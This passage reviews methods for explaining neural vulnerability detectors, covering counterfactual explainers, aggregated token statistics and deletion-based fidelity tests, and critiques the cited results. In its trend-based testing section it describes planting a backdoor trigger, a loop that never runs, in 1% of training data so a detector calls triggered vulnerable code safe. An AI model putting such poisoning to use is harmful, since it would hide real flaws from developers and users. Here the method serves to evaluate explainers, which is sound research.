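This standard is easy to meet by chance. In a 40-line function with three changed lines, five randomly chosen lines would include at least one changed line 34% of the time. If the rule for added statements raised the number of acceptable lines to eight, that figure would be 69%. Li and colleagues give no random baseline, so the eight-point lead over the other explainers is more informative than the 67% hit rate. With one statement per explanation, the hit rate was 5%, below the 7.5% expected by chance in the 40-line example with three changed lines.

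In their main example, a Linux kernel flaw, a driver reads the same user data twice, at lines 6 and 13, and another thread can change the data between the reads. IVDetect's subgraph contains line 13 and line 27, which the patch modifies, so it counts as a hit. But it omits line 6, without which a programmer can't see that there are two reads.

Li and colleagues report training the interpretation model on 80% of the detected functions, with the changed statements as labels. GNNExplainer as they describe it needs no labels, so it is unclear how they used them. If they used the labels to tune the explainer, the 67% partly measures how well it learned where patches occur.

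Generating subgraphs for all functions in Big-Vul took about nine days, or roughly four seconds per function. That speed is acceptable for one alarm but slow for a whole code base.

### The smallest change that flips the verdict

GNNExplainer looks for code that is sufficient to trigger the alarm. A programmer may be more interested in a counterfactual explanation, which identifies what would have to change for the alarm to stop. The two kinds of explanation can differ, as the results of the two token searches did in the previous section.

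For detector C, the subgraph that keeps the alarm covers lines 2, 5 and 7. A counterfactual explanation could be just the edge from line 5 to line 7, which leads the programmer to the buffer size, or just the edge from line 2, which leads to the harmless `source` array. For detector D, either edge alone keeps the alarm, so stopping it requires removing both.

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection*, developed CFExplainer to find such removals. It learns a soft edge mask as GNNExplainer does, but with the opposite aim:

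`L = α · P(ŷ | Ã, X) + (1 − α) · d(Ã, A), with Ã = A ⊙ σ(M)`

The first term is the probability that the detector keeps its original verdict ŷ on the masked graph Ã. The second, a cross-entropy, measures how much the masked graph differs from the original A. Raising α puts more weight on flipping the verdict and less on keeping the changes small. After 800 rounds of optimization, CFExplainer removes the lowest-weighted edges, eight by default. Removing fewer edges may be enough to flip the verdict, so it can then try all 255 combinations of the eight and report every one that does.

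Like GNNExplainer, this method needs gradients through the detector, which it uses to adjust the mask by gradient descent. A service that returns only scores doesn't provide those gradients, although Chu and colleagues describe the method as black-box.

The paper illustrates the idea with a flaw in FFmpeg, where a web server can send a negative chunk size. The program parses the size without checking its sign, calculates a buffer size from it and later writes outside the buffer. In this example, a subgraph that preserves the verdict covers the size calculation and the writes. The smallest counterfactual change removes only the edge that carries the chunk size from the parsing step to the calculation, so the programmer would look for the missing check there.

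They then trained four detectors on Big-Vul, each with a different kind of graph network, and tested CFExplainer against six other explainers. All four detectors were mediocre, with F1 scores of 51% to 56%. The table shows the percentage of explanations that contain at least one statement the patch deleted or modified.

| Explainer | GCN | GGNN | GIN | GraphConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFExplainer | 61.2 | 61.3 | 60.1 | 53.8 |
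| GNNExplainer | 59.1 | 61.3 | 53.4 | 53.1 |
| GNN-LRP | 56.0 | 59.9 | 54.9 | 48.7 |
| PGExplainer | 42.4 | 54.0 | 44.8 | 46.3 |
| SubgraphX | 43.1 | 41.5 | 36.8 | 42.5 |

Chu and colleagues report average improvements of 12% to 28% for CFExplainer, but these are relative to all six explainers together. Compared with GNNExplainer alone, CFExplainer has a clear lead only on GIN. Its precision was 13% to 14%, so the patch had not changed about six of every seven statements it highlighted. CFExplainer also did best when they removed the highlighted edges and checked whether the detector's prediction changed, but this test measures nearly the same thing that CFExplainer optimizes.

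CFExplainer is based on the claim that the smallest change reveals the root cause of a vulnerability. This holds only if the detector itself relies on the root cause, and the CFExplainer paper acknowledges that a detector with biased patterns can undermine the explanation. A programmer also can't remove an edge directly. As long as line 5 assigns `data` and line 7 uses it, the edge between them exists. The real patch for `save_record` keeps every edge and changes the numbers inside two nodes. CFExplainer never alters what is inside a node, so it can point to line 5 but can't find the repair.

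### Coca: robust training before explanation

Cao and colleagues argue that many explanations fail because the detector is fragile. Simple edits that don't change what the program does, such as renaming a variable, can change the detector's prediction. An explainer that alters the input and measures how the output changes will then highlight incidental features. Their system, Coca, therefore trains the detector to be robust before explaining its predictions.

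In the first stage, Coca creates variants of each function that behave the same as the original. It renames variables and functions, swaps operands, reorders independent statements, exchanges `for` and `while` loops, swaps the branches of an `if`, and replaces `switch` with `if`. Contrastive learning then pulls the vectors of a function and its variant together and pushes the vectors of different functions apart. A second training term groups functions with the same label. Coca then freezes the part of the network that produces these vectors and trains a classifier on its output.

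The second stage looks for a small subgraph that is both sufficient and necessary. Its loss is the subgraph's size plus two penalties. The first penalty is zero when the detector gives the alarm a probability of at least 0.75 from the subgraph alone, and the second is zero when it gives the alarm at most 0.25 from the rest of the graph. For both detector C and detector D, this stage returns the pair of edges. The pair is the complete evidence in each case, but a user can't tell from it whether the detector needs both edges or only one.

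Robust training raised the F1 scores of all three detectors that Cao and colleagues tested, for example from 34.6% to 38.1% for ReVeal. They then compared explanations with annotated statements in 10,000 vulnerable samples from another dataset, D2A. These are the results on the robust version of ReVeal, where overlap is the number of statements in both the explanation and the annotation divided by the number in either:

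| Explainer | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 23.1% | 47.3% | 17.1% |
| PGExplainer | 26.8% | 51.3% | 21.4% |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 39.1% | 34.7% | 28.7% |
| Coca | 49.5% | 58.4% | 45.0% |

CF-GNNExplainer, a counterfactual version of GNNExplainer, searches for the smallest change that flips the detector's prediction. It found fewer of the annotated statements but highlighted less irrelevant code, as expected from such a search.

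Coca's explainer had an overlap of 34.4% on the ordinary version of ReVeal, so robust training added more than ten points with the same explainer. The other explainers that Cao and colleagues retested also improved. For example, the overlap for IVDetect's explainer rose from 17.1% to 25.2%. These results support their claim that the detector limits how useful an explanation can be.

It doesn't show that the explanations became more faithful. Cao and colleagues would call an explanation that highlights `status` spurious even if the detector relies on that name. Renaming variables in training should remove that artefact, but others, such as a call to a library function common in vulnerable code, would survive all six transformations. Their concern about faithfulness applies more directly to detectors whose scores jump when an explainer removes an edge. But none of the six transformations simply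 deletes edges, so the scores of a detector trained on them may still jump.

Three students and two security professionals also each judged explanations for ten functions. They found 86% of the explanations sufficient for understanding the flaw. But they could already see the annotated flaw, so the study doesn't show whether the explanations would have helped them find it.

### Counterfactual explainers compared in 2026

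Newer counterfactual explainers can add edges as well as remove them. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) compared six explainers on artificial graphs, molecules, short texts and citation networks, and found no single best method. The study included CF², which Coca adapts for its explanations, but it did not include CFExplainer or test any code graphs.

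CF² usually proposed small changes but often found none that flipped the verdict, succeeding for 22% of the molecules and 1% of the graphs made from tweets. A simple search through combinations of up to two removals and two additions flipped it for 65% and 44%. D4Explainer, which generates altered graphs with a diffusion model, reached 90% and 82%, but its changes averaged eight to ten edges and training on the largest dataset took about 31 hours. In the artificial graphs, where the researchers knew which pattern determined the label, the explainers often changed irrelevant parts.

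The ability to add edges could matter for code, since many patches insert a missing check. The Libxml2 patch from the first section does this, and an explainer that only removes edges can't produce it. Unrestricted additions are also a problem, because most ways of adding an edge to a dependence graph produce a graph that doesn't correspond to any program.

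## Aggregated explanations of a whole detector

Summarizing a whole detector from local explanations requires units that recur across functions. Summaries therefore usually cover common tokens, such as `memcpy` or an opening bracket, or types of node and edge, such as data-flow edges, rather than variable names, which may occur in only one program.

### Means and counts

The simplest summary is a mean, but its result depends on which values are averaged. Suppose an explainer has scored the tokens in 100 functions. An opening bracket occurs in all of them, with a relevance of 0.05 each time. `strcpy` occurs in 10, with a relevance of 0.40. `sizeof` occurs in 40, with +0.30 in half of them and −0.30 in the other half, perhaps because the detector associates it with a careful copy in some contexts and a miscalculated size in others. The bracket is among the ten highest-scoring tokens in 60 functions,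 and `strcpy` and `sizeof` are whenever their relevance is positive.

| | `(` | `strcpy` | `sizeof` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over functions that contain the token | 0.05 | **0.40** | 0 |
| Mean over all 100 functions | **0.05** | 0.04 | 0 |
| Mean absolute relevance where the token occurs | 0.05 | **0.40** | 0.30 |
| Number of functions with the token in the top ten | **60** | 10 | 20 |

The bracket ranks first in any summary that gives more weight to frequent tokens. `sizeof` looks irrelevant in both signed means because its positive and negative contributions cancel to zero, although it accounted for 0.30 of the score in 40 functions, raising it in some and lowering it in others. Taking absolute values shows that `sizeof` contributes, but not whether it raises or lowers the score.

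*Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (Khati, Velasco and colleagues, 2025) provides a real example, though from a model that writes Python code instead of detecting flaws. For each token the model generates, the method searches for a small set of earlier tokens that is enough to preserve the prediction. It then sorts the selected tokens into syntax categories and combines the results over many prompts. In one test, the search selected "structural" tokens about 69,000 times per trial and loop tokens only 261 times. But the median probability was higher for loop tokens (0.092) than for structural tokens (0.064), and highest for exceptions, which the search selected just 43 times.

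Khati and colleagues conclude that the model relies more on shallow syntax than on program logic. The counts only weakly support this, because code contains far more structural tokens than loops. They also report that sorting tokens into categories roughly halved the entropy of the selections, which they take as evidence that the categories capture real structure. But merging outcomes can never raise entropy, so random categories would have lowered it too.

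### Comparing vulnerable and safe code

A summary of vulnerable functions alone can't show what sets them apart from safe ones. Ganz and colleagues therefore build two histograms. They take the 10% of nodes with the highest relevance in each function and count the node types, such as identifiers, literals and assignments, separately for vulnerable and safe code. They then convert the counts to shares and compute the chi-square distance between the two histograms:

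`χ²(x, y) = ½ Σ_i (x_i − y_i)² / (x_i + y_i)`

Here x_i and y_i are the shares of node type i in the two classes. The distance is 0 for identical histograms and 1 for histograms with no type in common. If identifiers, literals and assignments make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the relevant nodes in vulnerable code and 30%, 50% and 20% in safe code, the distance is ½ × (0.05 + 0.05 + 0) = 0.05.

Ganz and colleagues take a larger distance to mean a more informative explanation. On ReVeal, the three graph explainers scored 0.19 to 0.35, while none of the nine general-purpose explainers exceeded 0.07. But random relevance scores reached 0.40, and they also beat every explainer on Devign. A random tenth of the nodes has roughly the same mix of types as the whole graph, so the 0.40 probably reflects how much the vulnerable and safe code in the dataset already differ. A method can therefore score well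 on this measure without using the detector.

The very low distances arise because these explainers favor root nodes. Every graph has one, so each explainer's two histograms were nearly the same. When Ganz and colleagues removed the root nodes, accuracy fell by only 5% for ReVeal, 8% for the Java detector and 0% for Devign. They suspect that the explainers, not the detectors, focus on these nodes. Adding more functions to the histograms would not correct such an error, because the explainer repeats it for every function.

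Ganz and colleagues also counted edge types and found that several general-purpose explainers put most relevance on syntax edges. For the Java detector, SmoothGrad highlighted only syntax edges, in both vulnerable and safe code. On ReVeal, only GNNExplainer and PGExplainer gave the edges that Ganz and colleagues consider meaningful more relevance in vulnerable code than in safe code. They suspect that the detectors had learned artefacts, because the emphasis on unimportant nodes and edges recurred across explainers.

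The edge counts are weak evidence for that suspicion, because the general-purpose explainers did not score edges. Ganz and colleagues calculated each edge's score as the harmonic mean of its two nodes' scores, so a syntax edge and a data-flow edge between the same two nodes always get the same score, even if the detector uses only one of them.

### Rules from sets of tokens

Means and counts treat each token separately, while a rule can show that several tokens matter together. Zou and colleagues derive such rules from the token sets that their heuristic search finds. The rules are meant to help experts decide whether to accept a detector's prediction.

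An invented rule of this kind for the running example is "If a slice contains `new char` and `memcpy` but no `if`, the detector reports a vulnerability." Suppose 200 of 1,000 slices meet the condition and the detector flags 180 of them. The rule correctly predicts the detector's verdict for 90% of the slices it covers. If the detector flags 600 slices overall, the rule accounts for 30% of its alarms. If only 120 of the 200 slices contain a flaw, the rule is right about the code for 60% of them.

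An expert could use such a rule to reject an alarm, for instance when the code matches the condition but the copy clearly fits the buffer. But even a 90% match doesn't prove that the detector uses these tokens. In a synthetic dataset, the 200 slices might all come from one generator program and share some other token that triggers the alarm.

### Finding artefacts in the training data

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, used aggregated explanations to examine VulDeePecker. They trained it on 39,757 code snippets, 26% of them labelled vulnerable, after replacing names and numbers with symbols and cutting each snippet to 50 tokens. They then used LRP to find the ten most relevant tokens in each snippet and counted which tokens appeared most often:

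| Token | Share | Token | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| `INT1` | 70.8% | `char` | 38.8% |
| `(` | 61.1% | `]` | 32.1% |
| `*` | 47.2% | `+` | 31.1% |
| `INT2` | 45.7% | `VAR0` | 28.7% |
| `INT0` | 38.8% | `,` | 26.0% |

Brackets and commas are common in both classes, and the INT symbols often stand for buffer sizes. Arp and colleagues had already noticed that some buffer sizes occur almost only in safe code; for example, 115 of the 116 arrays of size 32 were in safe snippets. They concluded that VulDeePecker relies on combinations of artefacts. A year earlier, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, had suspected something similar after seeing semicolons, brackets and equality signs highlighted in VulDeePecker's input.

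Chance could explain the brackets' share in the table, which makes it less suspicious. If a 50-token snippet contains four opening brackets, ten tokens chosen at random include at least one of them 60% of the time, almost exactly the share in the table. `INT1` would have to occur about five times per snippet to reach its share by chance, so its position more likely reflects something the network does.

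But the symbols also hide the numbers, so a detector given `INT1` can't distinguish a 32-byte buffer from a 1,024-byte one and can't directly use the artefact that Arp and colleagues found in the buffer sizes. `INT1` could even be legitimate evidence. If equal numbers get the same symbol, the vulnerable version of `save_record` reserves `INT1` bytes and copies `INT0`, while the patched version uses `INT0` for both. A detector that compared the two sizes would have learned something about the flaw, and `INT1` would rank high in its explanations too.

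Stronger evidence comes from a simple baseline. Arp and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine, which adds up one weight per feature, on overlapping groups of three tokens. It has 18 times fewer parameters than VulDeePecker and ignores where in the snippet each group occurs. Its AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks vulnerable code above safe code, was 0.986, compared with 0.984 for VulDeePecker. At a false-alarm rate of 2.9%, the baseline found 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets and VulDeePecker found 81.8%. So a classifier can do well on this dataset without relating distant parts of the code. VulDeePecker probably works the same way, but this result does not prove it. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) also reports high performance from a classifier that uses only word counts.

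In *Explainability-based Debugging of Machine Learning for Vulnerability Discovery*, Sotgiu, Pintor and Biggio (2022) object that researchers often examine explanations one example at a time. They developed a systematic method that uses explanations to find problems in a model's design and training, and tested it on a CodeBERT model trained on the Devign dataset. The model performed impressively, but they found that its decisions consistently relied on spurious correlations. This is unsurprising because many of Devign's labels are wrong.

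Al Debeyan, Hall and Madeyski (2025), in *Emerging Results in Using Explainable AI to Improve Software Vulnerability Prediction*, applied integrated gradients to the 937 vulnerable functions that LineVul detected in a Big-Vul test set. They counted a line as contributing if its token scores added up to more than zero. In 39% of the functions, at least one comment line contributed, although comments don't affect what a program does. The threshold for contributing is very low, since a comment with a total score of 0.001 would count. They also found that 62% of the labelled vulnerable lines contributed, but they don't give the share for harmless lines, so it is unclear whether 62% is high or low.

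The explanations did, however, lead them to a serious problem in the dataset. In 29% of the functions labelled vulnerable, the patch had changed only comments. After deleting all comments, they removed the vulnerable functions that were now identical to their patched versions, which reduced the number of vulnerable functions from 10,900 to 7,716.

### Averages inside a language model

Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, aggregate activity inside the network instead of relevance scores for code. They gave Gemma-2-2b, a small general-purpose language model, 236 vulnerable and 236 safe functions from PrimeVul. For each neuron n in four of the layers, they calculated

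`S_n = mean activation on vulnerable code − mean activation on safe code`

Al Atiiq and colleagues also compared how sharply each attention head focuses on particular tokens in vulnerable and safe code. The five heads with the largest differences all focused more sharply in safe code. They call these heads "safety detectors" and argue that the model detects signs of safe code, such as boundary checks, and classifies code as vulnerable when those signs are absent.

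One of their own results contradicts this account. When they switched off one of the five heads, the model recognized only 61.5% of the vulnerable functions it had previously detected, and still classified 95.1% of the safe ones as safe. If the account were right, the model should have detected fewer signs of safety and flagged more functions as vulnerable.

Function length may explain the difference between the classes. Attention tends to spread more thinly over a long function, so heads would focus less sharply on vulnerable functions if these were longer. The vulnerable functions probably were longer, since Al Atiiq and colleagues counted 25,000 to 220,000 active units per layer for them and 5,000 to 15,000 for safe ones. Such large counts presumably add up all tokens and therefore grow with length. A comparison of averages can't separate what the model uses from other differences between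 the two groups.

The study also shows that averaging over different flaws can hide a pattern. Across all flaws, the overall size of the activations in the middle layers was about the same for vulnerable and safe code. For double frees alone, in which a program releases the same memory twice, the sizes differed by 1.10 standard deviations at layer 14. With 26 layers and several types of flaw to compare, a single high value could be chance, and Al Atiiq and colleagues acknowledge that they have too few examples for firm conclusions about individual types.

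### Interactions and order

No summary of local scores can restore information that the scores lack. Shapley values are the same for detector A, which needs both the small buffer and the large copy, as for detector B, which needs only one of them, so their averages over a thousand such functions would also be the same. Counting how often the two numbers appear together in the top k doesn't help, because they do so with both detectors. Deleting either number alone doesn't change detector B's output in any of these functions, so the average effect would suggest that it uses neither number.

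Sorting tokens into types also discards their order, as Khati and colleagues acknowledge for their method. For example, a length check can prevent an overflow only if it comes before `memcpy`, but it adds one conditional to the histogram in either position.

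## Deletion tests: what happens when the highlighted code is removed

If a detector relied on a piece of code, removing that code should change the detector's score. Deletion tests use this to check whether explanations are faithful, without needing labelled lines. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* shows why such a test is useful, using a code slice that reserves space for 50 wide characters and copies 100 into it. Integrated gradients highlighted the call to `wmemset`, which only fills an array. LIME highlighted the overflowing `memmove` and gave `wmemset` negative relevance. A programmer would prefer LIME's explanation, but that doesn't show which call the detector used.

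### Descriptive accuracy and fidelity

Warnecke and colleagues define descriptive accuracy as the score that remains for the originally predicted class c after they remove the k most relevant features:

`DA_k(x) = f_c(x without its k most relevant features)`

They plot this score for growing k and compute the area under the curve. The score should fall quickly if the explanation is faithful, so a smaller area is better. For VulDeePecker, they removed tokens by replacing their vectors with zeros. LIME had an area of 0.571 and integrated gradients 0.574, followed by LRP (0.625), LEMNA (0.764), plain gradients (0.856) and SHAP (0.869). The two methods that disagreed about `wmemset` were therefore practically equal on average, so these results don't show which was right about that slice.

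Ganz and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity. They remove a percentage of the nodes from every graph in the test set and measure how far the detector's accuracy falls, so a larger area is better.

Fidelity has two versions. One removes the highlighted part E, and the other keeps only E:

`Fidelity+ = average of f(x) − f(x without E)`
`Fidelity− = average of f(x) − f(E alone)`

Suppose a detector gives `save_record` a score of 0.93 and an explainer highlights lines 5 and 7. Blanking those two lines lowers the score to 0.31, while blanking everything else instead lowers it to 0.85. Fidelity+ is the first drop, 0.62, and Fidelity− is the second, 0.08. A high Fidelity+ suggests that the detector needed the highlighted lines, and a low Fidelity− suggests that those lines were enough.

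Cheng and colleagues subtract the second score, Fidelity−, from 1, so an explanation that scores 0.08 under the usual definition scores 0.92 under theirs, and higher is better. A reported Fidelity− of 0.08 is therefore very good under the usual definition but very poor under theirs. The rest of this section calls their version the keep-only score.

Neither version accounts for the size of the explanation. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, point out that an explanation that includes the whole input gets a perfect result on both. Comparisons between explainers are fair only if they all highlight the same amount of code.

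### Twelve explainers on three graph detectors

Ganz and colleagues tested nine general-purpose explainers and three designed for graphs on Devign, ReVeal and a detector for Java code. They removed between 1% and 75% of the nodes, starting with the most relevant. As a baseline, they gave every node a random relevance score. They reported the drop in accuracy as the area under a curve, which is roughly the average drop, so 0.18 means about 18 percentage points. For Devign they used F1 score instead, because its accuracy was only 56% to begin with.

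| Relevance from | Devign | ReVeal | Java detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.26 | **0.29** | 0.12 |
| Integrated gradients | **0.31** | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.10 | **0.34** |
| Grad-CAM | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Gradient times input | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| PGExplainer | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| GNN-LRP | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

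The four explainers missing from the table, including LRP and plain gradients, also scored 0.10 on ReVeal. Random relevance therefore beat eleven of the twelve explainers on that detector, all except CAM. The eleven include SmoothGrad, even though Ganz and colleagues had tuned its noise to do well on this test. CAM tied for last place on the Java detector, where random relevance beat it.

The eleven defeats are not independent pieces of evidence. Seven of the general-purpose explainers have almost the same values on ReVeal for all four of the study's quality measures, which suggests that they ranked the nodes in much the same way.

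Random relevance also probably didn't win by finding the evidence for ReVeal's alarms. The reported precision and recall imply that about 18% of the test functions were vulnerable and that ReVeal caught 58% of those. If deletion had removed all of these correct alarms and changed nothing else, accuracy would have fallen by 11 points. It could fall by 18 points only if ReVeal also started to flag safe functions when nodes were missing. For CAM, this could mean that it highlighted code the detector treats as a sign of safety. But random deletion doesn't target any particular code, so its 18-point drop suggests that ReVeal reacts to damage to the graph, regardless of which nodes are removed.

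### The root nodes

A deletion test is one reason Ganz and colleagues suspect that the explainers, not the detectors, focus on root nodes. Removing these nodes lowered accuracy by 8 points for the Java detector and 5 for ReVeal, but did not lower it for Devign.

The three figures support this to different degrees. Devign's zero means little, because the detector was only 6 points better than chance on a test set that was half vulnerable. The Java detector was about 38 points better than chance, so its 8-point loss is about a fifth of that advantage, which is a lot for nodes that contain almost no code. ReVeal's 5 points are also hard to dismiss, because its graphs have a median of 333 nodes.

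The root also collects information from the nodes below it, so a detector may well use the root's final vector. When the root is removed, the other nodes' vectors still hold the same information, and the score may hardly change. An explainer that highlights the root could then be right about the last layer and still mislead a programmer about the code.

### Ten explainers on seven detectors

Cheng and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2024, with four graph detectors, three token detectors and five explainers for each kind (DeepLIFT has a version for both). They used only vulnerable code that the detector had caught, removed the top one, three, five or seven tokens or nodes, and averaged five random selections as a baseline. These are the average drops in the score after removing the top seven tokens:

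| Explainer | TokenLSTM, SARD | TokenLSTM, Big-Vul | SySeVR, SARD | SySeVR, Big-Vul | VulDeePecker, SARD | VulDeePecker, Big-Vul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| LRP | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Gradient times input | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| SHAP | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
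| Random tokens | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Every explainer clearly beat random selection here, unlike on ReVeal. The difference may arise because Cheng and colleagues removed at most seven tokens, which left most of the code intact, and measured only whether alarms weakened, so new alarms on safe code couldn't raise the result.

LIME's lead is less impressive than it looks because LIME chooses tokens by removing some and recording the score, which is nearly what the test does. Its best result, a drop of 0.86 for SySeVR on SARD, is close to the maximum, since a score can't fall by more than its original value. A single token accounted for 0.59 of that drop, and the next six added 0.27.

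On Big-Vul, the same explainer and the same type of detector had a fidelity score of only 0.22. This may be because the detectors were much less accurate on Big-Vul, and an alarm with a score of 0.55 has less room to fall than one with 0.99. The evidence in real code may also be spread over more than seven tokens, or the explainer may be less faithful there. The fidelity score can't separate these causes, so we can learn little about LIME by comparing a 0.86 from one dataset with a 0.22 from another. Comparing explainers on the same detector and dataset is safer.

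Removing more tokens didn't always lower the score further. For SHAP on SySeVR and Big-Vul, removing five tokens lowered it by 0.15, and removing seven lowered it by 0.14. The sixth and seventh tokens may have counted against a vulnerability in context, despite their high relevance.

For the graph detectors, the results again depended on the combination of explainer and detector. GNNExplainer had the highest Fidelity+ on IVDetect but did worse on Devign, while DeepLIFT scored highest on DeepWukong and ReVeal. High fidelity also had little to do with whether an explainer highlighted the labelled lines, which the next section covers.

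The keep-only score was nearly useless. Random selections of nodes scored high on it for all four graph detectors, and on Big-Vul they did so while their Fidelity+ was low. Cheng and colleagues therefore concentrate on Fidelity+ for the rest of their analysis. The high random scores may be partly due to how they blank nodes. They set the vectors of the unselected nodes to zero but leave every edge in place, so the detector still receives the size and shape of the graph. If a function scores 0.60 and its blanked graph scores 0.45, the keep-only score is 0.85 even though the selected nodes contributed nothing.

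### Code unlike anything in training

The main objection to deletion tests is that they give the detector inputs it was never trained to handle. Removing `memcpy` from line 7 leaves `(data, source, 100);`, which no programmer would write. If a detector scores most broken code near 0.3, deleting almost any handful of tokens from a function that scores 0.93 lowers the score by about 0.6. The test would then show a large effect for every explainer, whether or not it had found the code the detector relied on.

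Zheng and colleagues argue more formally that training makes a network accurate on typical inputs, but a graph missing its most important edges is not typical, and neither are those edges on their own. The network's output for such graphs may therefore not reflect what it learned. *GInX-Eval* (2023) gives an example from chemistry in which a network received only the highlighted part of a toxic molecule, and its internal representation of that part was closer to those of non-toxic molecules. The equivalent for code would be a detector that scores two lines of a vulnerable function as safe only because very short functions usually are.

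He and colleagues measured how often this happens with photographs, using a separate method to detect unusual inputs. It classed 10% of the original test images as unusual, 64% after the most relevant pixels were removed, and 99.99% when only those pixels remained on a black background. At least for images, keeping only the highlighted part is therefore a more extreme change than removing it.

They also describe "random dominance", in which deleting random parts of the input lowers a model's score more than deleting the parts an explainer ranks highest. In one text example, removing the 20% of words that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered the score by 72%, while removing a random 20% lowered it by 88%. They also observed random dominance on a detector trained with VulDeePecker's data, though it was milder than on photographs. Random deletions there tended to make vulnerable code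 look safe and seldom did the reverse. ReVeal seems to have behaved differently in the study by Ganz and colleagues, so the direction of the error probably depends on the detector and on how the researchers delete code.

### Trend-based testing

He and colleagues propose a test that avoids deletion. They plant evidence in a known location, vary how strongly the network relies on it, and check whether the explanations change accordingly. The evidence is a backdoor trigger, a pattern added to some training examples along with a label the researchers choose, so that the network learns to output that label whenever the pattern appears.

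For the vulnerability detector, the trigger was a loop that never runs. He and colleagues added it to 1% of the data and trained the network to classify vulnerable code that contains it as safe. This worked for 98.5% of the triggered samples. Since the loop doesn't affect what the program does, it is a deliberately planted artefact. They then ran three tests:

1. In the first, they save several versions of the detector while it learns the trigger. For each version, they record the probability of the planted label and the share of the trigger that appears among the explainer's most relevant tokens. The result is the correlation between the two series.
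2. The second uses only the finished detector and inserts between 10% and 100% of the trigger. It again correlates the probability of the planted label with the share of the trigger that the explainer highlights.
3. The third needs no trigger. It saves versions of an ordinary detector during training and correlates the change in training loss from one version to the next with the change in the most relevant tokens. Explanations should settle down as the network does.

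If the probability of the planted label in the first test rises from 0.1 to 0.4, 0.8 and then 0.9, an explainer that highlights 10%, 30%, 60% and 70% of the trigger gets a correlation of almost 1. An explainer that highlights 50%, 40%, 50% and 40% gets a correlation of −0.31.

On the vulnerability detector, integrated gradients had the highest average correlation over the three tests, 0.45. A variant that combines it with SmoothGrad and squares the gradients came second with 0.30. He and colleagues class correlations between 0.3 and 0.5 as small, so even the best method's explanations matched this detector's behaviour rather weakly. On film reviews, integrated gradients reached 0.82.

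LIME must have scored below 0.30, although it tied with integrated gradients in Warnecke and colleagues' deletion test. Both groups trained a bidirectional LSTM on VulDeePecker's data, but they may have used different explainer settings. The contrast fits the suspicion that deletion tests favour explainers that also work by deletion.

Trend-based testing also has weaknesses. Correlation does not measure the overall level, so an explainer that highlighted only 1%, 3%, 6% and 7% of the trigger would get the same near-perfect result as the one with 70%. In the second test, a third of a loop is hardly more natural than code with a few tokens missing, because the training data contained only complete triggers. In the third test, an explanation can score well by settling down at the right time, even if it settles on the wrong tokens.

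The trigger is also a compact block that the network learns easily, whereas the evidence for a real overflow may be two numbers on distant lines. An explainer that is good at finding the trigger can still miss those numbers. The tests therefore show more reliably whether an explainer would reveal a simple artefact than whether it correctly explains the detection of an overflow.

### Sampling instead of complete removal

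Zheng and colleagues keep the deletion test but make the deletions smaller, so the altered graphs stay much closer to the training data. They remove each highlighted edge with probability 0.1, rather than removing all of them at once, and average the change in the score over 50 samples. For the other version of fidelity, they keep all the highlighted edges and 90% of the rest.

The researchers tested the correction on artificial graphs and molecules for which they knew the right explanation. They damaged that explanation by known amounts and checked whether fidelity fell as the damage increased. A perfect measure would have a correlation of −1 with the damage. Over eight combinations of dataset and network, the correlation for standard Fidelity+ ranged from −1 to +1 and was positive, the wrong sign, in four. The corrected version reached −0.99 or better in seven combinations. It failed completely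 in the eighth, where the other fidelity measures also failed.

The small deletions make it harder to detect joint evidence. Removing both edges lowers the score of each of the two graph detectors introduced earlier by 0.8. If each edge is removed with probability 0.1, the expected drop is 0.15 for detector C, which needs both edges, but only 0.008 for detector D, which needs only one of them. Each sample has a 1% chance of removing both edges, so there is a 61% chance that none of the 50 samples does and that the measured fidelity for detector D is exactly zero.

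Two proposals from 2026 develop these ideas further. In the first, *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, Proszewska and Siddharth (2026) sample many subgraphs that contain the explanation and count how often the verdict stays the same. They also sample subgraphs that don't contain the full explanation and count how often the verdict changes. They list 16 earlier studies that measured whether an explanation is sufficient, 14 of which had not accounted for unusual inputs. Their own tests covered artificial graphs, molecules, proteins and social networks, but no programs. On datasets without known explanations, they chose how many nodes to highlight by maximizing the sum of the two measures, which makes the results look better than they would with a fixed size.

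Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, build the random baseline into the score. Their measure, pertinence, is the share of steps in a deletion curve at which deleting in the explainer's order has lowered the network's output more than deleting in a random order. They stop when the predicted class changes or after 100 steps. They replace features with values from other graphs that the network classifies differently, instead of blanking them. For code, this would mean replacing a suspicious line with one from a function the detector classifies as safe, so the input would at least contain real code. They generated about two million explanations with eight explainers and found that several widely used methods had very low pertinence. But the edge version of their test still removes edges outright, so it can produce unusual graphs.

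### When the score falls and when it doesn't

A drop well beyond what random deletions of the same size cause is good evidence that the detector depended on something in the removed code, but not that it depended on every part of it. If an explainer highlights the 50 in line 5 together with six irrelevant commas, Fidelity+ may be just as high as for the 50 alone. Removing the highlighted tokens one at a time, as in a deletion curve, can show that the commas are irrelevant.

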